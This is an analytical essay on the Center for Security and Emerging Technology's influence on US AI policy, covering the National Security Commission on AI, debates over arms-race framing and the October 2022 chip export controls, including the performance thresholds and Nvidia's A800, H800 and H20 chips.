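The socialist magazine *Jacobin* thought this had already happened. Its *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) accused longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, of quietly pressing the White House to be more aggressive towards China. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) called economic hostility towards China the most serious danger of EA's influence and claimed that CSET appeared to have carefully directed the chip export controls of 2022. The criticism found some agreement within the movement. In an EA Forum discussion of the first article, under the same title,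 one commenter accepted the point about rising tensions and found it fairly concerning. The commenter also thought CSET had been a major contributor to the controls, but said that whether this was good depended on one's view of existential risk from AI.

CSET's defenders can reply that its staff criticised talk of an arms race from the start. Toner told Wiblin in 2019 that nuclear weapons were a poor analogy for AI, because a country either can build them or cannot, whereas AI gradually improves many kinds of software, much as electricity changed many parts of life. She and the China specialist Elsa Kania also discussed the problems with the arms race idea in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*.

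CSET also did not invent the US-China rivalry over AI, since China's AI plan and the American commission on AI both came before it. But in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, the interviewer Jordan Schneider recalled that the combination of China, new technology and national security was not a front-page topic in 2019, so a well-funded new centre could still have made it more prominent.

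In June 2023, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs*. It was the clearest attempt to stop others from using the race with China as an excuse not to regulate AI. The article argued that regulation would not let China overtake the United States, because Chinese language models lagged behind American ones, their makers depended heavily on foreign research and technology, and censorship held them back. This was a good reply to the industry's argument in 2023, but it relied on America's lead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025, a lawmaker who had accepted this reasoning could easily use it to oppose regulation.

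Danzig's premises can also support opposite policies. If rivals have lower safety standards, the United States could help them prevent accidents, as he proposed, or try to keep the technology from them. Withholding it might allow more time for safety research, but it might also make rivals hurry and stop sharing information about failures. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon and trusts American developers to use the extra time well may accept more tension with China, while someone who thinks a miscalculation between two nuclear powers is the greater danger probably won't.

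Toner herself had doubts by September 2025. According to Wiblin's summary of a later interview, she described CSET's analysis as influential in the chip controls but thought the strategy had become muddled. The objection is strongest here because officials could use CSET's work on China and ignore its work on accidents, and neither CSET nor Open Philanthropy could make them use both.

### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

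Other critics thought that catastrophic risk was getting too much attention. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said this could happen because Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so advocates may get only "one shot" at a law. Raji added that licences for advanced AI, which several people in Open Philanthropy's network supported, would favour the few companies that could meet the requirements.

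Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most powerful models would mainly burden companies that already had vast resources. A spokesman for RAND said analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Tessa Baker pointed out that some CSET researchers emphasised harms already happening.

CSET's publications support her. Arnold and Toner counted discrimination by software and false arrests caused by facial recognition as AI accidents. In one of their scenarios, developers train a skin-cancer app mainly on data from northern Europe, and hundreds of Black patients die after it misses their cancers. Hoffmann (2025) studied real incidents for CSET in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* and found that their number had surged. Treating AI failures as accidents therefore covers some of what Raji wanted Congress to discuss, though it fits copyright and privacy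 less well.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the objection in "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms" (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but it does not settle the argument about Congress, where staff time and committee hearings are limited.

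The Take It Down Act is modest evidence that talk of catastrophe did not crowd out attention to present harms. Congress enacted it in May 2025, after two years of such talk, and it criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But the victims were sympathetic and the images had few defenders, so the law's passage does not show that harder subjects such as bias received a fair hearing.

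### How Washington's language changed

Federal officials were already discussing AI as a contest when CSET opened. President Trump's order of February 2019 was titled *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Toner testified that June at a hearing called *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion*, and the commission's task was to consider the risks of engagement with China. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* places a month before the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the competitive talk.

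Policymakers in Washington said much less about catastrophe in those years, but Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters did introduce the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and Congress passed a version of it in that December's defence bill. The law requires the government to assess threats to civilisation, including accidental ones from emerging technologies.

Alarm about AI grew much stronger in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI could cause significant harm to the world, and later that month leading researchers and executives signed a public warning about extinction. In September, Murdick of CSET and Jeff Alstott of RAND, the Politico investigation's two main examples of policy experts, testified together in the Senate about long-term risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my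 soul". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for companies working on advanced AI.

The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of Congress's alarm better than the think tanks' work does. *AI Accidents* had been available for 16 months by then, and Congress had shown much less concern. ChatGPT let millions of people try a capable system for themselves, which a policy brief could not do. Think tanks probably had more effect on what lawmakers heard once they became interested, because they had witnesses and proposals ready. It is harder to say how much this mattered, since company executives and university researchers were giving similar warnings.

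Some of the concern about accidents also reached diplomacy. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Danzig had recommended this kind of agreement with an opponent, but that does not show that he or CSET caused it.

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the administration spoke much more about winning. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and in July the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. ChatGPT and the think tanks were still there, so the change of government more likely caused this shift. But competitive language had lasted through both administrations. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Biden's officials put technology at the centre of their China strategy but aimed for coexistence,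 since neither country could defeat the other without catastrophe, and that framing survived with some adjustments under Trump.

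## CSET and the National Security Commission on AI

From 2019 until early 2021, Jason Matheny ran CSET while serving as one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it and the president. His seat brought CSET's research unusually close to lawmakers. But Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and several other members came from large technology companies, so CSET's influence is hard to separate from theirs.

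### How the commission worked

Congress established the commission in section 1051 of the defence law for the 2019 fiscal year and asked it how to "advance the development" of AI for national security. The commission's *Preface* lists the subjects Congress wanted it to study, starting with national competitiveness and technological advantage, with the risks of military use and ethical concerns later. Congress set this agenda in August 2018, five months before Open Philanthropy launched CSET, so CSET was not responsible for the emphasis on competition.

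Six congressional committees nominated 12 of the commission's 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce nominated the other three, according to NSCAI's list. The members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Senator Richard Burr, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, nominated Matheny. Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's membership as one of his qualifications when it funded CSET, so he cannot have got the seat because of the grant.

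The executive director, Yll Bajraktari, had worked for Robert Work at the Pentagon for three years and then served as chief of staff to the national security adviser, H.R. McMaster. Federal departments lent the commission civilian and military staff, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*.

The commission started work in the spring of 2019. It sent Congress an initial report that July and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, along with quarterly memorandums and papers on the pandemic. Its members thought AI was changing too fast to hold their advice until the end. They unanimously approved the final report on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

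### The fight over open meetings

The commission held no public meetings in its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington, began requesting records and access to meetings in February 2019 and sued that September, according to its own account.

The lawsuit concerned two transparency laws. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission had to obey the Freedom of Information Act, which makes agencies hand over existing documents on request. In June 2020, he ruled that it also had to obey the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which makes advisory bodies announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records without waiting for a request. Law & Crime reported that he called these "Janus-like transparency obligations", after the Roman god who looks both backwards and forwards.

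EPIC settled the case in July 2021. In *EPIC's Winning Case Against AI Commission Comes to a Close*, EPIC (2021) claimed that the suit had forced the commission to hold public meetings. The commission called transparency one of its two guiding principles and pointed to five public sessions lasting about 15 hours in total, more than 2,500 pages of released records and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. That is a respectable amount of disclosure, but it doesn't resolve EPIC's complaint about the first year, since the commission had sent Congress its first two reports before McFadden ruled on open meetings.

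### CSET's part in the work

Apart from Matheny's seat, the best evidence of CSET's involvement is in the commission's notes. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) on technology protection, the detailed companion to one chapter of the final report, has 51 endnotes. Four cite a total of five CSET papers, and no other think tank is cited in more than one note. The CSET papers cover chipmaking equipment, Chinese recruitment of foreign scientists and technology transfer to China. NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, the online summary of the same chapter, also relies on CSET's translation of a Chinese government strategy. Technology transfer was one of CSET's strongest subjects, so its share of the notes was probably smaller in most other chapters.

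The commission had good reason to use outside research. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed export controls, but by March 2021 the department had not named any. The department's panel of outside experts on emerging technology did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would help relieve this shortage of technical advice.

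According to CSET, the two organisations also held a public event on 14 April 2021, where Bajraktari presented the final report, and Diana Gehlhaus of CSET and Justin Lynch, a research director at the commission, took part in a discussion of the AI workforce. The event shows a friendly relationship, but it took place six weeks after the commission had finished the report's text.

CSET gave two other examples of its influence to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge could publish only one, about the Pentagon's 2020 principles for using AI. CSET researchers had joined the drafting workshops, and the supporting documents listed two of them as consultants. Founders Pledge, which had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy, took this as some evidence of CSET's reputation but found no detailed study of its role. Schmidt also chaired the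 Pentagon advisory board that drafted the principles.

### From research to law

The commission made it easy for Congress to act. It supplied draft bills and executive orders with its recommendations, and members of the committees that had nominated the commissioners could put its language into the annual defence bill. Congress adopted several early recommendations this way in the defence law for 2021, before the final report came out. That law also created a task force to plan a shared computing resource for AI researchers, which both the commission and Stanford University had supported.

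Three of the commission's later proposals overlapped with CSET's research, and they fared very differently.

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial", under which officials would normally refuse licences to export the most advanced machines to China. It named extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which make the most advanced chips, and argon fluoride immersion machines, which make somewhat older ones. Denying China both would serve the commission's goal of keeping the United States two generations ahead in chips.

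The commission cited *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper by CSET's Saif Khan, when describing what each type of machine can produce and when discussing other tools that the allies might restrict later. But Khan's paper came out in January 2021, the same month as the commission's draft report, and the policy predated both. In 2019, American officials had pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Khan may well have shared his findings before publication, since his director sat on the commission. Even so, CSET is more likely to have helped make the proposal precise than to have come up with it.

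Congress did not pass this proposal into law, but the government pursued it through export rules and diplomacy from 2022. The October 2022 rules also went further than the commission had advised by restricting sales of high-end AI chips. The commission had warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could hurt American companies more than they helped. For high-end AI chips, it wanted sellers to certify that Chinese buyers would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and to report their sales every quarter.

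The commission also proposed a refundable tax credit for investment in American chip production, which would pay companies even if they owed no tax. Schmidt had pushed for attention to this subject in comments to the staff, writing that much of the future depended on "large investments in specialized foundries" and that the country needed a disaster plan in case it lost its overseas supply of chips. EPIC (2021) obtained the emails containing these comments through its lawsuit.

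In July 2022 Congress passed a law with subsidies and a 25% tax credit for chip factories. CSET's work may have helped, as it told its donors, but Congress had plenty of reasons to act without CSET or the commission. Senators had introduced a bill with a similar credit in June 2020, chip companies lobbied hard for the money, and a chip shortage in 2021 had stopped production at car factories.

Toner had argued since 2019 that the United States should make it easier for AI researchers to immigrate. The commission agreed and supported measures to attract and keep top researchers, including those from China. It cited a paper by CSET researcher Remco Zwetsloot for the finding that 85% to 90% of Chinese students who earn doctorates in the United States stay there. It also proposed special visa reviews for advanced students and researchers with links to foreign military or intelligence organisations.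 CSET's work on Chinese recruitment programmes informed that part of the report.

The House passed a bill in February 2022 that would have exempted many foreign scientists with doctorates from the limits on permanent residence, but negotiators dropped the exemption from the final chip law. CSET had good data on this question and technology companies wanted much the same reform, but neither could overcome the usual deadlock over immigration in Congress.

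### Safety beside competition

The contents page of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) gives a rough idea of the commission's priorities. The draft devotes nine pages to autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in warfare, four to testing and reliability, and 47 to seven of the eight chapters on technological competition. The final version had the same 16 chapters. Inside Defense observed that the commission approached most of its findings in terms of competition with China, and The War Zone headlined its article on the 756-page report *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021).

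The commission's few pages on safety made serious proposals. It wanted "justified confidence" in AI systems, which it divided into reliability, cooperation between people and machines, testing, leadership and accountability. CSET was publishing introductory briefs on similar subjects at the time. But the commission's argument for testing, which someone who cared only about military strength could accept, was largely that unreliable systems would go unused because soldiers would not trust them and the public would not support them.

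The commission thought autonomous weapons might reduce accidental civilian deaths by being more precise, but could escalate a conflict if they were badly designed or used. It opposed a worldwide ban. It urged the United States to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Biden and Xi agreed on that principle more than three years later.

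This resembled Danzig's proposal to work with opponents on preventing accidents. But Danzig saw the limits of human supervision as a reason for caution, while the commission concluded that American forces needed AI because people could not defend themselves against machines making thousands of moves a second. It wanted the military to adopt the technology carefully but warned that delay would leave the next generation to fight with outdated equipment.

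### Schmidt's interests and CSET's influence

While he chaired the commission, Schmidt also invested in the industry that stood to gain from its advice. He and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies in that period, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) republished. Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal ethics office, called this "absolutely a conflict of interest" but said it was "technically legal". EPIC noted that the government had withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure, which was far longer than the other members' disclosures.

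The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that Schmidt had also sought personal and business connections with China's AI industry while warning Washington about it. He travelled to China two weeks after the commission published its interim report in November 2019. His philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, did not respond to the group's request for comment, and his later think tank declined to comment. But Congress wanted members who knew the industry, and the other 14 also approved the final report, so the report is unlikely to have simply served Schmidt's investments. Several of those members, however, also worked for companies that sold AI or cloud computing.

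Schmidt's interests do help to explain the report's call for more spending. When he presented its recommendations, he said that "to win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership", VentureBeat reported. More public money for AI would benefit technology companies and the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy's case for CSET did not call for such funding, and it warned officials against pursuing superiority single-mindedly. The call for more spending therefore probably owed little to the funder's views.

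CSET's influence is clearest in the factual material on chip equipment and Chinese technology transfer, where the commission cited it. Its influence on testing is much harder to identify, because the Pentagon wanted reliable systems too, as Matheny and his funder did, and had adopted its own principles a year before the final report. The members voted unanimously, so the published text does not show which passages Matheny argued for or what he failed to get.

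Schmidt and the commission's staff could also promote its ideas without CSET. Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari later formed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank funded by Schmidt's foundation. EPIC described the think tank as a private version of the commission. Another former commission staffer, Chris McGuire, later worked on chip controls in the White House.

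## CSET's chip research and the export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment used to make advanced chips. Four people from CSET, Tarun Chhabra, Jason Matheny, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan, worked in the Biden White House while officials prepared the rules, as did Chris McGuire from the national AI commission. No other policy of this size has such close links to CSET. But the rules departed from Khan's 2020 recommendations, which aimed to keep China buying its best chips from abroad.

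### Who can withhold chips and the machines that make them

A chip is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations. The company that designs a chip often doesn't make it. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers use to train AI models, and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. In 2022, TSMC made 92% of the most advanced chips that American companies designed, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022).

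To make a chip, a factory coats a disc of silicon with a thin film, adds a light-sensitive layer and prints a circuit pattern on that layer by lithography. Other machines etch away the unwanted parts of the film and check for defects. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same space, which makes a chip faster and cheaper to run. Manufacturers name each generation of chips by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

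Few companies can afford to make the most advanced chips. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 companies that made or planned to make chips at 180 nm, but only three at 5 nm: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. A factory for the newest chips cost more than $10 billion.

Companies from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had more than 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2%. Only ASML, a Dutch company, and Nikon of Japan sold lithography machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nm or below, and only ASML made the EUV machines needed for the newest chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan supplied much of the other equipment. A factory needs a machine for every step, so a government can stop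 production by withholding one essential type. A stage that so few firms or countries control is called a chokepoint.

Khan and Flynn thought China had little chance of making all this equipment itself in the foreseeable future. It lacked experienced engineers, the machines were extremely complex, and established companies had a long head start. By 2017, one Chinese state fund had spent $8.3 billion on chip factories but only about $1 billion on equipment and materials.

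The United States could therefore withhold the machines, the finished chips, or both. If it withheld only the machines, China would remain a customer for the chips. Withholding the chips too would limit Chinese AI more in the short run, but China's own chipmakers would no longer face their strongest foreign competitor at home.

### What CSET's researchers proposed in 2020

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020), a CSET report published in February 2020, proposed ten ways for the United States to work with its allies on AI. Chhabra was one of its five authors. The third proposal was to "exploit hardware chokepoints" through joint export controls that would make China more likely to stay dependent on imported AI chips. Most of the others covered shared datasets, privacy research, exchanges of AI researchers and common standards for testing, rather than restrictions on China.

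The same month, Flynn (2020) warned in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* of serious security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, but accepted that export controls were complicated tools that had to balance competing interests. Carrick Flynn had come to CSET from the EA-linked Future of Humanity Institute.

He and Khan set out the full argument in a paper published by the Brookings Institution in April. They argued that if China learned to make the best chips, it could use them in any weapon or surveillance system it liked. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan withheld the machines, China's advanced factories would gradually wear out and it would have to buy chips from democracies, which could refuse to sell to the army or the police while supplying everyone else. Khan and Flynn wanted exports "for peaceful commercial purposes" to continue,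 because China would have less reason to make its own chips if it could buy good ones.

They estimated that strict controls would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. When they gave more weight to advanced chips, the estimated drop was from 3% to 0.2%. They also argued that equipment companies would lose little in the long run, since the world would need the same number of chips and other countries would build the factories instead. This last claim is weaker than the others because it depends on demand moving smoothly to other countries, and on China failing to build its own equipment with the money it could no longer spend abroad.

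They proposed that the allies refuse nearly all licences for lithography equipment capable of 45 nm or below, a technology that had reached mass production in 2007. The 2022 rule was narrower, because its main limits on equipment applied to factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or advanced memory.

In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, published in August, Buchanan (2020) gave policymakers a simple way to think about AI. Machine learning uses computing power to run algorithms that learn from data, so a government can try to influence any of the three. That summer he also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington paid too much attention to data and too little to computing power, where America and its allies had the advantage. The article, which Al Majalla reprinted under the title *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, suggested that officials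 consider restricting exports of "certain processors or manufacturing equipment". Buchanan, then at CSET, had therefore raised the possibility of denying China some chips two years before the government did so.

CSET's institutional advice was closer to Khan's. It recommended that the administration taking office in January 2021 put export controls on equipment. For AI chips, it recommended only end-use controls, which would block sales for particular purposes. Matheny similarly called for joint controls with allies on the equipment needed to make advanced chips when he testified to the House Budget Committee in September 2020.

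### From think tank to White House

By 2021, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny and McGuire had all joined the Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. They worked at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, and the White House science office. Chhabra led the NSC's work on technology, and Khan was a director under him. Matheny held senior posts in both offices until he left for RAND. Buchanan joined the NSC on loan from Georgetown and later became the White House's special adviser on AI.

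McGuire was a career civil servant. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that he began in the science office and then spent almost three years at the NSC. Buchanan also counted Teddy Collins as part of the small team. In its report on alliances, CSET had thanked Collins for his suggestions.

CSET's papers had prepared them for their first assignment, equipment controls. The Wire China found that they were told to work on these as early as the presidential transition, and only later extended the plan to AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said the group had become convinced of the importance of computing power in 2020. That year, researchers at OpenAI published "scaling laws" showing that models improved predictably with more computing power, and GPT-3 soon demonstrated this in practice.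 If AI depended this heavily on chips, selling them to China would give it much of what it needed to catch up.

End-use controls could hardly prevent this, because the same data centre can serve both commercial and military customers. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that Chinese cloud companies already sold computing and cybersecurity to the security services and would presumably sell them AI too. He also rejected the idea that continued sales would discourage China from making its own chips. In his view, China had decided to become self-sufficient after the first Trump administration's measures against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and it usually bought a technology until it could make its own.

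That is the main disagreement between the 2020 plan and the 2022 rule. If China was going to spend just as much on its own chips either way, selling it American ones did little to keep it dependent and gave it computing power. If a ban made China spend more, or made its technology companies buy from Huawei when they would have preferred Nvidia, Khan and Flynn's original caution was right. China had large chip subsidies long before 2022, which supports Chhabra's view, but subsidies alone do not make companies want to buy Chinese chips.

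The plan also needed a way to control chips that never passed through the United States. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington authority over goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington could use it to stop a factory in Taiwan from supplying a customer in China. The team had settled on this rule by the end of 2021. As Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reportedly asked at a Christmas party why the government shouldn't use the rule against Russia too. The government did so right after the invasion in February 2022, months before applying the rule to China's AI chips.

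Former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls who won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Biden approved them by early 2022 but wanted them to be narrow. The government then spent months negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, while Nvidia prepared to produce the much more powerful H100 chip. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. One former official said this made the need for speed clearer, though the controls were not a response to it. That month, officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

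### How the rule worked

The rule published in October had two tests for a chip, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both.

The first measured how fast a chip calculates. Engineers take the number of operations it can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiply it by the length of the numbers it works on, in bits. The multiplication is there because a chip can do more operations in a second if the numbers are shorter, so a count of operations alone would make the same chip look faster or slower depending on the setting. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was

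312 × 16 = 4,992.

The second test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), exactly the A100's speed. This speed matters in training because a large model has to be divided among many expensive chips, which sit idle when slow links delay the results they send each other.

The A100 met both tests. Officials normally refused licences for China, so in practice it was banned there. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. Its score was still 4,992, but it did not meet the second test, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. Nvidia also made a version of the H100 with slower links, called the H800. The H100's score was more than three times the limit.

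In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link speed test. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 were covered. The department also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips that each stayed below the limit. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he wished the team had used this measure in 2022.

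Nvidia adapted again with the H20, which had a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below a new lower limit of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Its density was about 2.9, and the rule covered chips with that score only if their density was 3.2 or more. But the H20 had very fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models.

| Nvidia chip | Calculation score | Link speed (GB/s) | Needed a licence under the 2022 tests | Needed a licence under the 2023 tests |
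|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

According to CSIS (2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, DeepSeek trained R1, its model of January 2025, on H800 chips. The first version of the controls had allowed Nvidia to sell those chips for a year. R1 is therefore better evidence that this version had the wrong second test than that the controls failed, though critics often cite it as proof of failure.

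The other half of the rule required licences for sales of equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and barred American citizens and residents from helping those factories without permission. The restriction on Americans had an immediate effect because many of the engineers who serviced the machines were American.

### How far CSET influenced the decision

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the AI commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in working out possible controls and their likely effects. Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had developed the theory in 2019 and 2020, long before they could get the government to act. Allen is a good witness because he belongs to a rival think tank, although he, like the officials, favours export controls. These accounts and the officials' careers make it hard to argue that CSET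 was irrelevant.

The government was already moving in this direction before CSET published its chip papers. In 2019, the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars companies from receiving American technology without a licence. Companies avoided the restriction by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop this. It also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the list. McGuire told The Wire China that his group had learned from these actions that the government had the legal tools to cut China off.

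Some officials had also begun to control AI itself. On 6 January 2020, a month before the first of CSET's chip papers, the Trump administration announced that exporters would need a licence for certain AI software that analyses satellite images, as Bown (2020) recorded in a paper for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Chhabra credited Matt Pottinger, who had led work on China at the Trump NSC, with starting the technology policy that Chhabra inherited.

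Other think tanks had similar ideas. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, which dates from Mark Esper's time as defence secretary, suggested that controls on chipmaking equipment were America's best chance to slow its competitors' AI. In April 2020, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* used the chip industry to illustrate why democracies needed a new approach to high-end exports, and CNAS (2021) recommended joint equipment controls just before Biden took office. Without CSET, the new administration would still have had a proposal for equipment controls, though perhaps a less detailed one.

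Another reason for the controls was weapons development. In April 2021, the government put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List for supporting military modernisation, after reports that one of them had helped to simulate hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. In the October 2022 rule, the Commerce Department wrote that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and it also mentioned surveillance.

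Chhabra's recollection suggests that weapons were more the public argument for the controls than the main reason for them. He told ChinaTalk that developing language models was a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest uses for people to understand. He added that these uses did not need enough chips for export controls to affect them much. Concern about hypersonic missiles probably helped the team win over other departments, and it would have justified blocking specific supercomputer centres, as the government had already done, but it explains less well why the rule covered every commercial buyer in China.

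Sullivan's position on competition with China is the strongest rival explanation for the breadth of the controls. In a speech on 16 September 2022, he said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". This broke with the AI commission, which had wanted a lead of two generations. The Carnegie Endowment describes the controls as part of a wider strategy that included industrial policy and alliances and systematised what earlier officials had begun. On that view, an administration determined to compete through technology would sooner or later have restricted exports of AI chips, whoever was on its staff.

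But Sullivan made his speech after the team had spent more than a year on the plan. Buchanan said that Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" when most of the White House was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The plan needed both the national security adviser's support and somebody who could tell him which chips mattered. Most plausibly, some equipment controls were likely anyway, but a broad ban on AI chips before the release of ChatGPT owed a lot to these few officials. CSET had given several of them time to study the subject together. It deserves less credit for the decision to ban the chips, because it had publicly advised the government to keep allowing the sale of most of them.

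### Jacobin's charge and the officials' defence

In making a case against CSET in May 2023, Jacobin argued that public documents showed longtermists had been key players in the controls, which many commentators had attributed to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. In a more specific follow-up article in February 2024, Jacobin said that senior officials who were well placed to decide the contents of the rule had written and spoken extensively, while at CSET, about using export controls to slow China's progress in AI.

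The later interviews confirm this, but the magazine's evidence about motive is weaker. Matheny had long been concerned about human extinction, and Flynn had worked for an institute that studied it. But Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper makes a conventional security argument about weapons, surveillance and industrial capacity. Imbrie and colleagues did warn that competitors might rush AI into military systems without enough testing, and that AI in early-warning systems could make crises less stable. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* argued in 2021 that control of advanced chips would help democracies ensure that technology was developed "safely and ethically". Neither passage is about superintelligence, and a reader with no interest in longtermism could agree with both.

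Neither Buchanan nor Chhabra replied to Jacobin by name in their interviews with ChinaTalk, but Buchanan addressed the suggestion that a belief in very powerful AI lay behind the controls. He said the policy did not depend on that belief, since the chips were useful for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Chhabra was franker about how much the team was thinking of future AI systems. The two accounts are compatible, because officials can have one reason that persuades them and another that they expect to persuade everyone. But the critics are right that the public heard more about the second. By the time of the interviews, Chhabra ran national security policy at Anthropic, which supports export controls, and Buchanan advised the company.

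Buchanan told a story about Matheny that comes closest to showing an effective altruist's way of thinking. Once the team had found the chip controls, Matheny asked how many similar measures there were and whether they could do the same for ten other things. Buchanan thought no other option had nearly as much leverage. Open Philanthropy chose its grants by looking for a few actions with very large effects, so the movement may have influenced how these officials searched for policies, but not which country they worried about.

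Some people in the movement accepted part of Jacobin's case. In the EA Forum discussion of the first article, the commenter who thought CSET had been a major contributor rejected the claim that the controls had devastated supply chains, arguing that they did not limit other countries' production and that many chip factories had spare capacity. Others argued about whether Eric Schmidt counted as a longtermist. Dean Ball, a former Trump official and a lead writer of the administration's 2025 AI plan, disputed the stated motive for the controls. He told The Wire China that stopping the Chinese military was "a nice lie" people in Washington told themselves, and that the controls were really about economic competition. The objection that such competition feeds an arms race applies whichever motive was real.

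### What the controls did to China's chips and AI

The United States acted alone in October 2022 to show its allies that it was willing to bear some of the cost. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow. An expert told War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, that this was a political success and a significant milestone because the countries had agreed on joint controls in peacetime, outside the usual international bodies, to deal with China in particular. The Japanese and Dutch rules remained looser than the American ones. The three governments disagreed over which machines to cover and whether engineers could keep servicing machines already in China.

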